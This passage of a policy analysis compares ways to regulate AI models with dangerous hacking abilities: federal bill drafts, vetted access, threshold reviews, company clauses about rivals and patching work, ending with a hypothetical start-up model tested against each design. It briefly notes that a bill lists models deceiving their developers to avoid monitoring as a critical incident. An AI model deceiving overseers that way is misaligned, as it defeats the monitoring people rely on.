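The SAFE draft goes furthest and would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability needs no list of dangerous abilities, because a court looks at the harm afterwards, but it deters only companies that a court can reach and that have something to lose.

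SAFE would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such bounds could give defenders either more time or less. If American closed models are five months ahead of foreign open-weight ones, and the American companies then work at half speed for six months, they make three months' progress while their rivals make six, so the lead falls to two months. But if the rivals depend heavily on copying American models, they will slow down too.

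Nobody can yet say how well organisation-level duties work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed and those that passed mostly match what companies already did. Foreign developers are the main gap. An American law can require a Chinese laboratory to publish a safety plan, but officials would struggle to inspect the laboratory, and its model weights may already be on computers worldwide.

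### Access for vetted users

Tiered access gives a model's strongest abilities only to people the developer has checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

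This works well when the substitute is a service used in place of possession, but it does nothing about an open-weight model of similar ability. It also gets harder to maintain as the group grows. If each of 100 organisations independently has a 1 percent chance in a year of letting an attacker into its account, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does.

Vetting also disadvantages small defenders, who rarely have the contacts to get on the list. Closed models may then refuse to help them in an emergency, as happened to Hugging Face. A developer could reduce this problem by verifying security staff in advance, when there is time to check them.

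### Lists with fixed review dates

Officials can keep a list and promise to revise it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, they would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much stricter bill introduced in September 2026, would start from 10^25 operations and have officials adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

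AISI's February 2026 estimate gives a rough idea of how often controls would need review. It estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows 2.4 times in six months, nearly six times in a year and about 34 times in two years. Computer thresholds in the 1990s fell behind when the relevant figure was doubling only about every 13 months. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, when, by the same estimate, models could complete hacking tasks 14 times as long as at enactment. The draft partly allows for this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

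A review date works better if the control expires on that date unless officials renew it. Otherwise a busy agency can meet its deadline by announcing that nothing needs to change.

### Company clauses about rivals

AI companies' safety frameworks face the substitution problem whenever a rival releases something dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company reduce its safeguards if another developer released a model with a high-risk ability and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

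Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar clause, with a promise to press the US government for regulation. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Meta went further in February 2025 by reserving its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that definition, a model does not cross the threshold if a good enough substitute exists anywhere. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

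Such clauses let a company judge its model by marginal risk, which is reasonable when the model and its substitute are equivalent for the harm in question. But the company benefits from finding them equivalent, and the ExploitBench results for Kimi K3 show how easily a general score can make a substitute look better than it is.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay ahead of the rival's prevents one kind of race. If two companies both followed it, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But a third developer with no framework could still lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

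### Preparing defences

If substitutes will arrive anyway, defenders can use the time before then to repair software flaws. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses, so this is the only approach here that works against substitutes nobody has thought of.

Repairing vulnerable code requires a lot of dull work by people who may not have time for it. In the roughly six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers fixed 75 of the 530 or so serious flaws it reported to them. At that pace the rest would have taken more than eight months, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. Having more people check and repair code would probably have helped more than restricting the model for another month.

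Some of the preparation is government work. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Gottheimer wants more staff and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect hospitals, water systems and local governments, the organisations most likely to install a fix late.

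Defences are harder to prepare against harms that have no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch, and some poisons have no good treatment.

### The objection to broad rules

Critics argue that broad rules are vague, costly and open to arbitrary use. A company can check a chip's score against entry 3A090 in a minute, but it is harder to check whether it has taken enough care to satisfy a broad rule.

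Controls that do not depend on a complete list can be vague. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 US law requires companies to report certain cyber incidents, but that four years later there was still no settled definition of which ones. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent. One careful assessor might put that chance at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, and there is no data to settle which is right.

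Definitions improve with drafting. The June version of the federal bill left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed. The July text added this deception to its list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident listed require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Officials may therefore learn of a problem early, even if their power to act on it is limited.

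Supporters respond to concerns about cost by arguing that the heaviest duties fall on companies that spend billions. Representative Scott Peters also argued, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that the FRONTIER Act would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Trahan's revision weakens Peters's argument because it would keep state laws that offer people more protection.

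Arbitrary use is the most serious worry. The official who would run the FRONTIER Act could decide which measures apply to which developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that, under the July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote. But narrow measures can be arbitrary too. The June 2026 order named only two models, and the government never fully explained it.

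The best protection is therefore to limit how officials use a power, whatever it covers. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to get a federal judge's approval before blocking a model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and reserves emergency orders for a "serious and immediate danger". Approval takes time, though, and a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. Short emergency orders that expire without court confirmation would address both the delay and the risk of official overreach fairly well.

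### The designs compared, and one model run through them

| Design | Substitutes it catches | What it misses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | Any unlisted export, if the exporter knows its use | Buyers who hide their plans; published software | Some stopped shipments; missed sales leave no trace |
| Control of a complement | Every route that needs the input | Cheap, one-off uses | Chip controls still bind after four years, with large leaks |
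| Ability trigger | Efficient or distilled models | Untested abilities; later changes | Tests work for hacking; mandatory US review is still a proposal |
| Developer duties | Everything a covered company builds | Small and foreign developers | Too recent to judge |
| Vetted access | Use of a service in place of possession | Open-weight models; hijacked accounts | Mythos Preview, for about five months |
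| Fixed review dates | Items just under an old threshold | Anything new between reviews | Computer thresholds still fell behind |
| Company clauses about rivals | None; they relax safeguards once a substitute exists | Developers without a framework | Companies judge themselves |
| Preparing defences | All of them, once users install the fix | Harms with no quick fix | Repairs slower than new models |

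Suppose an American start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. It trains the model with another 10^25 operations, mostly to teach it to find and exploit software flaws. The resulting model builds working exploits for 16 of 41 test flaws, while the best free model does so for five. The start-up has earned $40 million in three years and spent $300 million. It plans to sell access for four months and then publish the weights.

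This model falls a tenth short of a threshold of 10^26 operations. The July FRONTIER Act would not cover it for the same reason, and the official in charge could not lower the threshold to include it. Even if the model were slightly larger, the start-up would have few duties, because the company is too small for either tier. If their definitions covered a developer of this size, MONITOR would require approval and SAFE would require government testing.

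An ability test would easily detect the model, since 16 exploits compared with five is a large difference. But someone would have to order it. A 30-day review would fit within the four months if it began promptly.

Chip controls would do little here. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the start-up could do its extra training on 4,000 H100s in about 73 days, and an American company can rent those freely. If a Chinese company rented the same chips in Malaysia, the data centre would need a licence for them.

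During the four months of sales, a catch-all would matter only if the start-up learned what a foreign customer was planning and the law treated access to the model as an export. Vetting customers would do more, since the start-up could sell at first to security companies and software maintainers and watch how they used the model. Neither measure would work once the weights were published. A larger rival with a clause like OpenAI's might then consider relaxing its own safeguards, but it would have to show that the two models were equally dangerous.

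If the vetted users found 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers working at their spring 2026 pace would fix a little over 200 before the weights came out. Either doubling the number of people doing repairs or persuading the start-up to wait another four months might raise that to more than 400.
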